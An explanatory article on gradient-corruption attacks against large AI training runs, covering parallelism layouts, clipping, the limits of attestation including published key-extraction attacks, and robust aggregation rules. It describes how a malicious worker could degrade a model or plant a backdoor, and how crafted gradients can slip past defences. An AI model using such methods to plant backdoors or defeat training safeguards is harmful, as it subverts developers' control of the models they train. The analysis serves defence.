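# Can one malicious worker corrupt a large AI training run through its gradients?

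## How thousands of accelerators produce one gradient

Gradient corruption is an attack in which someone who controls part of the hardware used to train an AI model feeds false numbers into the calculation that adjusts the model. Developers train large language models on thousands of accelerators, which are specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). At every step, groups of these chips each work out how the model should change, and the system applies the average of their answers. One subverted machine therefore contributes a little to every version of the model, including the final one.

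Attestation, a signed hardware report of the firmware and software a machine has loaded, can show that the machine started in the right condition, but not that the numbers it sends an hour later are correct. Nobody has published a test of this attack on a training run of frontier size, so any answer has to draw on theory, experiments with smaller models, and the accidental errors of faulty chips. How that evidence applies depends on how training divides work among machines, which determines how much one machine can affect.

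### One training step

A language model is a very large function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. It is a convenient example because Meta's engineers described its training in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025).

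Each training step starts with a batch of text. For most of Llama 3's training, a batch was 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 16 million tokens in total. In the forward pass, this text goes through the model's 126 layers in order. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and turns it into a new list for the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the actual text.

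The backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse. Each layer receives the rate at which the loss changes with its outputs, and uses it to compute how the loss changes with its weights and with its inputs. It passes the result for the inputs to the layer before it. The results for the weights, collected over all layers, form the gradient, a vector with one number per parameter that shows how to change the parameters to lower the loss.

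Many groups of accelerators do this at once on different text. If N groups compute gradients g₁ to g_N, the system forms the average ḡ = (g₁ + … + g_N)/N. An all-reduce is an operation that sums a vector across workers and gives every worker the total. Large systems usually split it into two steps. A reduce-scatter gives each worker the total for one slice of the vector, and an all-gather then sends every worker the results computed from each slice. Llama 3's training software worked this way and added the gradients in 32-bit numbers, although the model computed in 16-bit ones.

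Clipping comes next. The system measures the length of ḡ and shrinks the vector if it is longer than a set threshold.

Last, the optimizer converts the gradient into a change in the weights. Llama 3 used AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of past gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). It moves each parameter by roughly η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate, and also shrinks it slightly towards zero. Dividing by √v cancels most of the gradient's scale, so the size of a move depends more on how consistent a parameter's gradient has been than on how large it was. This favours an attacker who makes small, steady changes to the gradient over one who makes a single large change. Such an attacker would also have many steps to work with, since Meta's planned learning rate schedule for Llama 3 covered 1.2 million.

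### Three ways to divide the work

At two bytes per parameter, 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes. Each of Meta's H100 GPUs has 80 gigabytes of memory, which must also hold activations and the optimizer's running averages. No single GPU can hold the model, so engineers split both the model and the batch across many GPUs.

Data parallelism splits the batch among replicas, which are groups of accelerators that each hold one full copy of the model. Each replica processes its own share of the text, and the replicas average their gradients once per step. Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers into stages on different workers, which pass activations forward and gradients back. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so that several accelerators each multiply by part of the same weight matrix and then combine their partial results. Tensor parallelism requires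 by far the most communication between chips. In Llama 3, the accelerators had to exchange data four times in every layer, so Chu and colleagues kept each tensor group inside a single eight-GPU server, where Nvidia's NVLink connections are much faster than the network outside.

Llama 3's main layout had 16,384 GPUs, arranged as 8 (tensor) × 16 (pipeline) × 128 (data). The pipeline needed 16 stages to fit the model into memory, so each replica took 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, or sixteen servers. Each of the 128 replicas worked on 16 of the 2,048 sequences.

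So one server was one pipeline stage of one replica. It held about eight of the 126 layers and computed gradients for roughly a sixteenth of the parameters. But the activations a stage sends forward affect the calculations of every later layer, and the gradients it sends back affect those of every earlier layer, so false values from one server can spoil the whole replica's contribution. The replica is therefore the natural unit for counting influence, and each of the 128 replicas supplies about 0.8% of the averaged gradient.

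The figure moves with the layout, and not always in the reassuring direction. Earlier in the run Meta used 8,192 GPUs and 64 replicas, which doubles the share. Near the end, Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens of much longer text, in sequences of up to 131,072 tokens. For this the engineers added context parallelism, which cuts one sequence into pieces for different GPUs. Only eight data-parallel groups remained, each of 2,048 GPUs. The sum for any one parameter still ran over 128 GPUs, but the sixteen GPUs that shared a sequence also exchanged intermediate results in every layer. False values from one could in principle affect its whole group, an eighth of the average. (In practice somewhat less, because Llama 3 let tokens draw only on other tokens of the same document.)

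*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Nvidia system that can train without a pipeline. The team tested its speed on 12,288 GB300 GPUs, four to a machine, using an internal model with 2 trillion parameters, in short runs rather than a finished training run. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token visits only a few of many alternative blocks, called experts. The GPUs worked in groups of 64, with the experts spread across each group. Each GPU took one sequence of its own through all the layers. It stored only 1/64 of each large weight matrix outside the experts and fetched the rest from the other 63 GPUs in its group just before use.

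A four-GPU machine in this layout supplies 4/12,288 of the average, or 0.03%, if we count only its own sequences. But it also processes its neighbours' tokens and sends them weights, so bad output can reach the gradients of all 64 GPUs in its group, which is one of 192. It can also spread beyond the group through the stored expert weights, which eight groups share.

| Layout | GPUs | GPUs that depend on one another's results | Such groups in the average | Share of one group |
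|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, earlier phase | 8,192 | 128 | 64 | 1.6% |
| Llama 3, main phase | 16,384 | 128 | 128 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3, long sequences | 16,384 | 2,048 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Fan and colleagues, no pipeline | 12,288 | 64 (more for expert weights) | 192 | 0.5% |

Some large training runs still use pipelines. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training of the Swiss open model Apertus scaled to 4,096 GPUs, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how it combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. The 70-billion-parameter version of its successor still used a pipeline on 512 nodes, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Runs have also grown. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which covers the communication software Meta built for Llama 4, reports start-up measurements at 96,000 GPUs. If replicas stayed at 128 GPUs, a run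 that size would have 750 of them, and each would supply 0.13% of the gradient. This is only an illustration, since bigger models tend to need bigger replicas.

### The attacker

From here on, we assume the attacker controls only one machine, which for Llama 3 means one server with eight GPUs. The attacker takes over the machine after it boots, so its attestation report looks normal. The attacker knows the training code, including the layout, the optimizer and the clipping threshold, and can read whatever passes through the machine, but cannot edit the shared dataset or the checkpoints (the saved copies from which a run restarts).

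These limits matter because an attacker with either of the excluded powers would not need to corrupt gradients. Someone who can edit the dataset can use data poisoning, which *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines as injecting malicious examples to manipulate the resulting model. Someone who can write to the checkpoints can replace the weights. Both are real threats with their own defences.

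The closest published work is on decentralised training, where separate parties contribute the hardware. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), the adversary controls one intermediate pipeline stage but not the dataset or the whole model. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) ranks three attackers by strength. The weakest can only make machines fail, the second can also steal data in transit, and the strongest, the only one relevant here, can alter the activations or gradients themselves.

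Researchers in distributed computing call such a machine a Byzantine worker, meaning one that may send anything, whether through a fault or malice. The definition covers both a chip that multiplies wrongly once a week and a saboteur who picks every number based on what the other workers will probably send, so a guarantee that holds against Byzantine workers holds against both. A plain average has no such guarantee, even against a single Byzantine worker.

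One goal an attacker could have is to degrade the model, by stopping the loss from falling or by leaving the finished model worse than it should be. A crude attack is easy to carry out, but engineers watch the loss, so they can easily notice the attack and go back to a checkpoint. A subtle attack, in which the developer pays full price for a slightly weaker model, is harder to notice because nobody has trained the same model without the attack for comparison.

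The other aim is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a trained model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored chatbot might refuse dangerous requests but comply when the prompt contains a certain odd phrase. Ordinary tests do not reveal the behaviour because they do not contain the phrase. Almost any wrong vector degrades a model, but a backdoor requires one that pushes the model towards a particular behaviour, which must then survive all the honest steps that follow. Much of the literature calls degradation an untargeted attack and a backdoor a targeted one, but Lu and colleagues at one point define the two terms the other way round, so "degradation" and "backdoor" are less ambiguous.

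There are four places in a step where the attacker can act.

- The data the machine reads. The attacker can swap text in the machine's memory and leave the stored dataset intact. The result is a correctly computed gradient of the wrong text, so checking the arithmetic alone would not expose it. In a pipeline this is awkward: the first stage consumes the input tokens and the last stage compares predictions with the right answers, so one server can falsify the questions or the answers but not both, and a server in the middle sees neither. In a layout like Nvidia's, where each GPU handles whole sequences, any machine will do.
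- Its arithmetic. The attacker can flip the gradient's sign, scale it up, or add a vector prepared in advance.
- The messages it sends. A machine can compute correctly, keep a spotless local record and send something else. In a pipeline the messages include activations as well as gradients, and *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on checking pipeline stages, argues that false activations are just as threatening and that work on Byzantine workers has neglected them.
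- The sums or weights it holds for others. Each Llama 3 GPU finished the sum and applied the optimizer for its own shard of about 25 million parameters, and every replica then received the result, so on that shard the 0.8% share sets no limit.

### What clipping limits

The 0.8% is a share of the number of vectors in the average, and averaging does not limit the length of each vector. Clipping may limit it, depending on what the system clips.

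The system usually clips the averaged gradient, ḡ. Given a threshold c, it replaces ḡ with ḡ · min(1, c/‖ḡ‖), where ‖ḡ‖ is the gradient's length, or norm. In the arrangement Fan and colleagues describe, the system computes one global norm over the whole model, counting every element once. Clipping is meant to keep an unlucky batch from changing the model too much.

Clipping the average limits the length of the gradient that the optimizer receives but hardly limits its direction. If c = 1, suppose 127 honest replicas all send the same vector of length 1, while the attacker sends one of length 12,800 at right angles to it. The average then has a component of length 0.99 in the honest direction and one of length 100 in the attacker's. Clipping divides both by about 100. The result has the permitted length of 1 and points almost exactly in the attacker's direction, with about 1% of the honest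 gradient left.

An averaged gradient with a norm of 100 would stand out on any chart where engineers expect 1, but the attacker can send a smaller vector. A vector of length 128 still gives the attacker's direction as much weight as the combined direction of all the honest replicas, and it raises the norm before clipping only to about 1.4.

A malicious worker could also interfere with the gradient norm. No accelerator holds the entire gradient, so each sums the squared values in its own shard, and the system computes the norm from the total. A worker that reported an extremely large sum would shrink the averaged gradient to almost nothing for that step. AdamW would still change the weights by nearly the usual amount, because it uses running averages of past gradients, but the model would miss what it should have learned from that batch.

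Clipping each replica's gradient to a maximum length of 1 before averaging limits the attacker's contribution to the average to 1/128, or about 0.8%, however long the original vector was. The attacker can no longer dominate the average by sending a very large gradient, but small, steady pushes could still add up over more than a million steps.

This version has drawbacks, including for honest workers. The gradient from one replica's 16 sequences is noisier than the average over 2,048, and noise makes a vector longer. A threshold that suits the average would shrink honest contributions at nearly every step, so the engineers would have to set a higher one, which would also let the attacker contribute a larger gradient.

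Clipping a replica's gradient also requires its full length, which can't be computed until the backward pass has finished on all 128 GPUs. But both Meta's and Nvidia's systems save time by summing gradients while the backward pass is still running. Nvidia's can also do part of the addition inside the network switches, so that the receiving GPU gets a total instead of the separate contributions.

If each worker clips its own gradient, the attacker's machine can skip that step and send the gradient unclipped. The receiver therefore has to enforce the limit on each worker's gradient before adding them together.

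## Design analysis: what attestation at boot says about later gradients

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing one bit of the file gives a very different number. Measured boot uses hashes to record what software a machine starts. Each piece of software hashes the next before handing over control, and stores the result where later software cannot erase it. Attestation adds a signature so that someone elsewhere can trust the record.

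On current GPU servers, attestation comes with confidential computing. The training software runs inside a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so the server's own operating system cannot read or change it. This is called a trusted execution environment, and Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends the protected area to its GPUs.

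### From power-on to a signed report

On a server with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, the process goes roughly as follows.

1. A loader records the hash and version number of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines, in hardware registers. Intel describes this step in its TDX white paper.
2. The module hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine. The result is a 48-byte value that IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft internet standard, lists as MRTD.
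3. As the virtual machine boots, its software adds the hash of each further component to a set of runtime registers. Adding a hash h to a register R replaces R with H(R ‖ h), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order. According to documentation from Phala, a company whose tools run software inside TDX, the first register covers the virtual hardware.
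4. The developer's verifier sends a nonce, a random number that prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The virtual machine includes the nonce in its report, and the Quoting Enclave, an isolated program on the same host, signs it. enclaive's *Attestation Report* describes the signed result, which Intel calls a quote.
5. The GPU goes through a measured boot of its own. It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, as ACM Queue explains, and returns its own signed measurements.
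6. The verifier traces both signatures back to the manufacturers' certificates, checks that nobody has revoked those certificates, and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The developer supplies the expected values for the virtual machine. Nvidia publishes them for the GPU's driver and start-up firmware, and Intel calls them "golden measurements" in its guide to the combined check.

AMD's processors build a single launch digest one page of memory at a time. The owner of the virtual machine can sign the expected digest in advance, and according to AMD, the firmware compares the two at launch. The key that signs the attestation report is specific to the chip. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* traces the key's certificate through an intermediate certificate to AMD's root.

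A failed attestation check does not always mean an attack. On some Hopper GPUs, a diagnostic procedure can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements. Older drivers then report a mismatch, which Nvidia attributes to the repair rather than an attack.

### What else has to be true

To conclude from a passed check that a gradient the machine sends later is correct, a developer also needs all of the following.

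1. The approved code is correct.
2. The approved code is still what runs.
3. The code reads the data assigned to that machine.
4. The hardware computes correctly.
5. The gradient arrives unchanged from the machine that computed it.
6. Nobody has stolen the keys that sign the reports.

If any of these is false, the gradient can be wrong while the report remains valid.

### The code

Because a hash only identifies code, attestation can't detect a malicious change made to the training program before the developer computes the expected hash. Every machine would attest the altered program as approved, so such a change is a bigger problem than one subverted machine. Code review protects against it, as does having several people build the program independently and compare the results.

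Boot measurements also need not include training scripts and configuration files that load later, unless the developer adds them. The Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* gives a small example. On SEV-SNP, the launch measurement leaves out the contents of the table that tells a virtual machine which processor features it has, though AMD's security processor checks that table against a policy and the owner can add checks. An attacker would gain much more by changing an unmeasured file that sets the learning rate or selects the training data.

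Memory encryption helps keep the approved code in place after boot by shutting out the host's administrator, but it does not protect the virtual machine from its own bugs. An attacker who exploits a flaw in software such as the program that reads training files can run code inside the protected area without changing the boot measurements. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, so the intruder can control the GPU too.

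A new report would not reveal this. An SEV-SNP machine can produce one at any time, according to enclaive, but the launch information in it still describes the machine as it was at launch.

The protected area has also had vulnerabilities. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that could let a malicious host corrupt a running virtual machine's stack pointer, the value that marks the top of the memory area where a program keeps local data and return addresses. AMD has released mitigations.

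### Data, arithmetic and messages

Training text arrives long after boot, a batch at a time, so no boot measurement covers it. Encrypted storage and checksums make it harder to alter the text on its way to the machine, but they don't stop an intruder from swapping it in memory afterwards.

Attestation does not test a chip's arithmetic either. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) distinguishes Nvidia's attestation, which establishes a device's identity, firmware and configuration, from methods that check its results by recomputing some of them. A faulty chip that passes its tests will also pass attestation, and so will a chip whose memory bits an attacker has flipped.

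Messages are better protected, at least on recent hardware. Meta trained Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which encrypt traffic to and from the CPU but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). For H100 servers, Nvidia's alternative was to give all the connected GPUs to one customer and treat the links between them as private. Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on the B300 version, the host still runs the software that controls the switches between the GPUs, and the virtual machine can see only part of their state.

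Traffic between servers needs its own protection. If a network switch adds up gradients in transit, it has to read them, so the encryption must end at the switch and the developer has to trust the switch too. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the attestation the company offers for its newest NVLink switch chip and several network cards.

These measures stop outsiders from altering gradients in transit. But a subverted machine has the right encryption keys, so its false gradients still pass authentication.

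### Stolen signing keys

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots, so an attacker needs physical access to the server. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the same weakness. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This saves memory and time, but it leaks information to anyone watching the connection.

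The third, WireTap, came out in September 2025 and worked on Intel servers with the older DDR4 memory. It extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. An attacker could use that key to forge reports for SGX, Intel's older system for protecting single programs.

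TEE.fail followed in October and extended the threat to TDX and the newer DDR5 memory, again for less than $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted a key from an Intel machine with the highest trust rating, "UpToDate". With that key they could sign any SGX or TDX report, including reports for software running with no protection.

The team presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as its own, alongside a subverted Intel attestation. It then ran GPU workloads outside the protected area while passing Nvidia's check. The Nvidia signing key stayed secret, but this was little help to the verifier, because the GPU report relies on the CPU's report to show which machine the GPU belongs to. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the confidential virtual machine is the "trust anchor" of Nvidia's system.

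One remedy is to put the GPU's report inside the CPU's before signing, as in the system described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026). This should stop a worker from using a GPU report borrowed from another machine, as long as Intel's key is safe. Someone who has the key could sign a new CPU report containing a borrowed GPU report.

Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from a program inside a virtual machine on AMD's newest processors, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Other attacks have defeated those reports without that key. Keysight (2025) recounts that researchers used Battering RAM to get an AMD processor to attest an altered virtual machine as genuine. According to KU Leuven, the attack needed a device costing less than €50. Fabricked, an attack from 2026, needs no physical access. It exploits the way AMD's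 processors set up their internal connections during boot, and Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious cloud host read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports.

The manufacturers mostly replied that their protections were never meant to cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope. After the two earlier attacks, Intel had pointed customers to an optional integrity mode that helps against Battering RAM and advised them to check the physical security of the machines they rely on. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also calls another physical attack, on AMD's security processor, out of scope, but it lists fixes from December 2025. Nvidia heard about TEE.fail in June 2025 and acknowledged the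 problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

No software update will fix the encryption in existing Intel processors, so the practical defence is to know where a machine is and who controls it. Ordinary attestation doesn't include this information, an omission that Flashbots, a company that builds Ethereum infrastructure, calls the "physical-access gap". Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a machine sign a certificate for its chip's unique identifier. The verifier then compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. This check added about 5 milliseconds in tests. A forged report fails the check if its signing key was stolen from a chip outside the organisation, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own processors.

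A developer with its own data centre can do this easily, because it already has a list of its machines. The remaining physical risks are a technician with access to the servers and someone who tampers with them before delivery. Sakurai leaves both out of scope.

### What attestation is good for

Stolen keys are most useful to an attacker who wants to boot altered training code and still pass the attestation check. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine after boot does not need them. Without attestation, neither attack would be necessary, because anyone with administrator access to a server could replace the training program on its disk and restart, and the change would survive every later restart. Attestation blocks that route and forces an intruder whose code exists only in memory to break in again after each reboot.

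Attestation also lets the developer tie each message to a known machine. A virtual machine can create a key pair and include the public key in its attestation report, and the developer can then accept only messages that use that key. If a gradient later looks suspicious, engineers know which server to remove, provided they recorded it before adding it to the others. This also prevents one machine from posing as ten, which matters because any method that tolerates a minority of bad workers works only if workers are counted correctly.

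### Runtime measurement and signed data

Measuring more software, and continuing to measure it after boot, can narrow the gap between boot and gradient. The runtime registers still accept measurements after boot, so the software can hash every script, library and configuration file before loading it. An attacker who changes one of those files leaves a record that can't be erased until the machine restarts. But an attacker who injects code directly into memory loads no file for the software to hash, and once in control can also stop the hashing.

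Control-flow attestation goes further by recording the path a program takes as it runs, so a verifier can detect a jump to code that should not run. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards this for programs that run across a CPU and a GPU. It would make hijacked code harder to hide, but it could miss a corrupted gradient because gradients are data. Matrix multiplication follows the same path whatever numbers go in, so changing a few million of them in memory may leave no trace in the record.

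A developer could sign a manifest of the training text that lists the hash of each block of data and the step and replica that should use it. The attested program would reject any block whose hash did not match. This would stop a malicious storage server or network from substituting text and catch honest mistakes such as reading the same file twice. *PAL*M* (2026) develops a related idea, attesting properties of large generative models, on TDX and H100 hardware. It assumes that the processor and GPU work as described and excludes physical attacks.

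An intruder inside the virtual machine could still check the right block against the manifest and then train on a different one. But because the manifest specifies which block the machine should have read, another machine can repeat the calculation using that block, the approved code and the weights from the start of the step, then compare the gradients.

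## Theory: what robust aggregation guarantees against one bad worker

Attestation cannot show that a gradient is correct, so a developer may have to accept that some gradients are false and change how the system combines all of them. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of a minority of bad gradients, whatever they contain.

The theory uses a simplified model of training in which a server receives one vector from each of n workers, up to f of which are Byzantine. The honest vectors are independent samples around the true gradient. The Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and see every honest vector before choosing their own. In Llama 3's main phase, one bad machine can corrupt its whole replica's contribution, so a "worker" here means a replica, with n = 128 and f = 1.

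Much of this research is about federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model on their own private data. A run inside one company is an easier case, because the developer can shuffle the text so that every replica sees a similar mix. But the theory assumes that the server combining the gradients is honest. In Llama 3's training, each GPU does the server's job for its own shard, and no aggregation rule can protect a shard that the malicious machine holds.

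### Why averaging fails

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted sum of gradients tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Suppose the server computes F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where none of the weights is zero, and worker n wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ.

Substituting this into the sum cancels every honest term and leaves F = U, which completes the proof.

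In a plain average of n vectors, every weight is 1/n. If 127 honest replicas all send g and the attacker wants the average to be −g, it must send −128g − 127g = −255g. The attacker doesn't need to know the other vectors exactly, because an error of e in its estimate of their sum moves the average by only e/128. But it must send very long vectors, and the theorem assumes no limit on their length. If the receiver first clips each replica's gradient to a fixed maximum length, the result is no longer a sum with fixed weights, so the theorem does not apply.

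### Five alternatives to the average

- **Krum**, from the same paper, outputs one of the vectors it receives. Each vector Vᵢ gets a score, s(i) = Σ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 other vectors closest to it, and the lowest score wins. Krum needs n > 2f + 2. Its proof also assumes that the gradient is long compared with the noise. With one bad replica in 128, the true gradient would have to be about 16 times as long as the typical error in a single replica's gradient.
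- **Coordinate-wise median** treats each parameter separately: Fⱼ = median((V₁)ⱼ, …, (Vₙ)ⱼ). It tolerates any number of bad workers below half, on the assumption that the honest values for a parameter are independent samples from the same distribution.
- **Trimmed mean** sorts the n values for each parameter, drops the f largest and f smallest, and averages the other n − 2f. It has the same limit and the same assumption as the median. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, also describe variants that keep the values nearest the median.
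- **Bulyan** runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f vectors. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3 and assumes, like Krum, that honest vectors lie close together. The second stage is there because a large error in one parameter hardly changes the distance between two long vectors, so Krum can miss it.
- **Clipping around a running momentum** starts from a reference vector M, built from earlier steps, and limits how far each worker can pull away from it: F = M + (1/n) Σ (Vᵢ − M) · min(1, τ/‖Vᵢ − M‖). Each worker moves the result by at most τ/n, so f bad workers together contribute at most fτ/n. The bad workers must be a minority, and the main assumption is that M stays close to the honest gradients and that τ suits their spread.

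To see how the aggregation rules differ, suppose five workers train a model with one parameter. Four are honest and send gradients of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6, which have a mean of 1.1. The fifth is malicious and first sends −20, a crude attack, then 0.75, a subtle one.

| Rule | Result if the bad worker sends −20 | Result if it sends 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −3.12 | 1.03 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
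| Trimmed mean | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With n = 5 and f = 1, Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbors, then outputs the value with the lowest score. In the crude attack, it outputs 1.0, which scores 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10, while the attacker's −20 scores about 869. In the subtle attack, it outputs the attacker's 0.75, which scores 0.05² + 0.25² = 0.065, compared with 0.0725 for 1.0. The plain average has the wrong sign after the crude attack but comes closest to the honest mean after the subtle one.

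### How much error must remain

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule by its worst case. It divides the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest vectors by the variance of the honest vectors (their average squared distance from that mean). The robustness coefficient κ* is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible inputs and all choices of which workers are honest. A smaller coefficient is better, but no rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f).

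Suppose 127 replicas send the same vector and one sends a different one. If the odd one is bad, the honest vectors are identical, so the rule should output their common value. But the bad replica could instead be among the 127, and then the honest mean would lie 1/127 of the way from the common value to the odd vector. The server can't tell the two cases apart, so a rule that outputs the common value in the first case also does so in the second. Its squared error there is 1/126 of the variance of the honest vectors, so no rule can guarantee a smaller ratio.

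The worst-case error is therefore at least √(1/126), or about 9%, of the honest spread (the square root of the variance). Even without an attack, the average of 127 honest gradients has a random error of about this size. But random errors change direction at each step and largely cancel over time, whereas an attacker can push the same way at every step.

For one bad replica in 128, Krum's coefficient is at least 0.98, so its error can be about as large as the whole spread among honest replicas. The error can be this large because Krum outputs a single replica's gradient and loses the benefit of averaging the others. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after Krum appeared. If MultiKrum keeps 127 of 128 vectors, their bounds put its coefficient between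 0.03 and 1.29, a range too wide to show whether it comes close to the minimum.

### Strong aggregators and RandEigen

These coefficients measure the error relative to the honest spread in all directions combined. In a model with d parameters, the combined spread can be up to √d times the spread in any single direction, or about 636,000 times for Llama 3's 405 billion parameters. An error that is small relative to the combined spread can therefore be far larger than the honest spread in the direction an attacker targets.

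Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, call a rule weak if its worst-case error grows with √d, and they put the median and the trimmed mean in this group. A strong rule has a bound that does not depend on d:

‖F − μ‖ ≤ β · √‖Σ‖,

where μ is the honest mean and ‖Σ‖ is the honest variance in the direction where it is largest. According to Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, strong rules achieve a β of order √ε, where ε is the corrupted fraction. A lemma in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) bounds the squared error in proportion to the corrupted fraction, which gives the same square root.

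The square root comes from how bad vectors affect the variance. If a fraction ε of the vectors lie a distance D from the rest, they shift the mean by εD and add roughly εD² to the variance in that direction. If a filter removes vectors until the added variance is no more than the honest variance σ², then D is at most σ/√ε and the shift is at most σ√ε. With one bad replica in 128, the bad vector can lie about 11 standard deviations from the rest, which shifts the mean by about 0.09 standard deviations.

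Earlier filters of this kind were too slow for large models because their running time grew at least as fast as the square of d. Lee and colleagues designed a faster one, RandEigen.

1. It compresses each gradient by random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between vectors. With their settings, 405 billion numbers would become about 2,700.
2. It estimates the direction in which the compressed vectors vary most.
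3. It removes vectors at random, with a probability proportional to their distance from the mean along that direction. The farthest one always goes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance stops changing, too few vectors remain, or it reaches a limit of 2f rounds. With one bad replica, this means two rounds at most.
5. It averages the original, uncompressed versions of the vectors that remain.

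The team tested RandEigen on small image classifiers with about 262,000 parameters and on BERT, a language model with about 134 million. In the main comparisons, 20% of the workers were malicious. A backdoor attack on BERT had a success rate of 100% under plain averaging and 6.6% under RandEigen. The HiDRA attack is designed to place its vectors just inside the fixed thresholds of earlier filters. When the server used those filters, HiDRA cut accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10%. With RandEigen, which has no such threshold, accuracy stayed at 93.4%. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy slightly, by less than 2%, because it also removes some honest gradients.

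The proof is weaker than these results. RandEigen's theorem gives β = √20 · (2/ε + 2), which gets worse as the corrupted fraction ε gets smaller. For one replica in 128, β is about 1,154, while a bound of order √ε would be around 0.09. RandEigen may well do much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that a lone bad worker has only a tiny influence. It also requires ε ≤ 1/12. Llama 3's long-sequence phase would not satisfy this, since one machine could affect a group that supplied 1/8 of the gradient.

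### Attacks within the normal spread

A bound on distance does not guarantee that the model improves. Gradient descent lowers the loss only if the combined vector has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point broadly the same way. As training converges, the true gradient gets shorter while the noise remains, so a small error can make the inner product negative. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) calls attacks that exploit this "inner-product manipulation".

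Their bad workers sent the average of the honest gradients, reversed and multiplied by a factor ε (here a scale, not a corrupted fraction). Against the median, every positive factor they tried worked, and their analysis favours a large one because it puts all the bad values on the wrong side of the honest ones. Against Krum, a small factor worked best because the bad vectors were identical and close enough to the honest ones to get low scores. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training failed under both rules, but 12 of the 25 workers were bad in the median tests and 11 in the Krum tests, the most that each rule is supposed to tolerate.

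Baruch and colleagues made the bad vectors even harder to distinguish from honest ones. For each parameter j, they estimated the honest mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, and had every bad worker send μⱼ + zσⱼ. If z is small enough, some honest vectors are farther from the mean than the bad ones, so a rule that removes outliers may remove honest vectors first.

The CIFAR-10 test used a network with about a million parameters and 51 workers, about 20% of them corrupt, with z set to 1. Without the attack, the network's accuracy was only 59.6%. The attack reduced this by 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. Plain averaging did best, with a drop of 28%, because the honest majority diluted the bad values. Under Krum, accuracy fell by 33% even when only 5% of the workers were corrupt.

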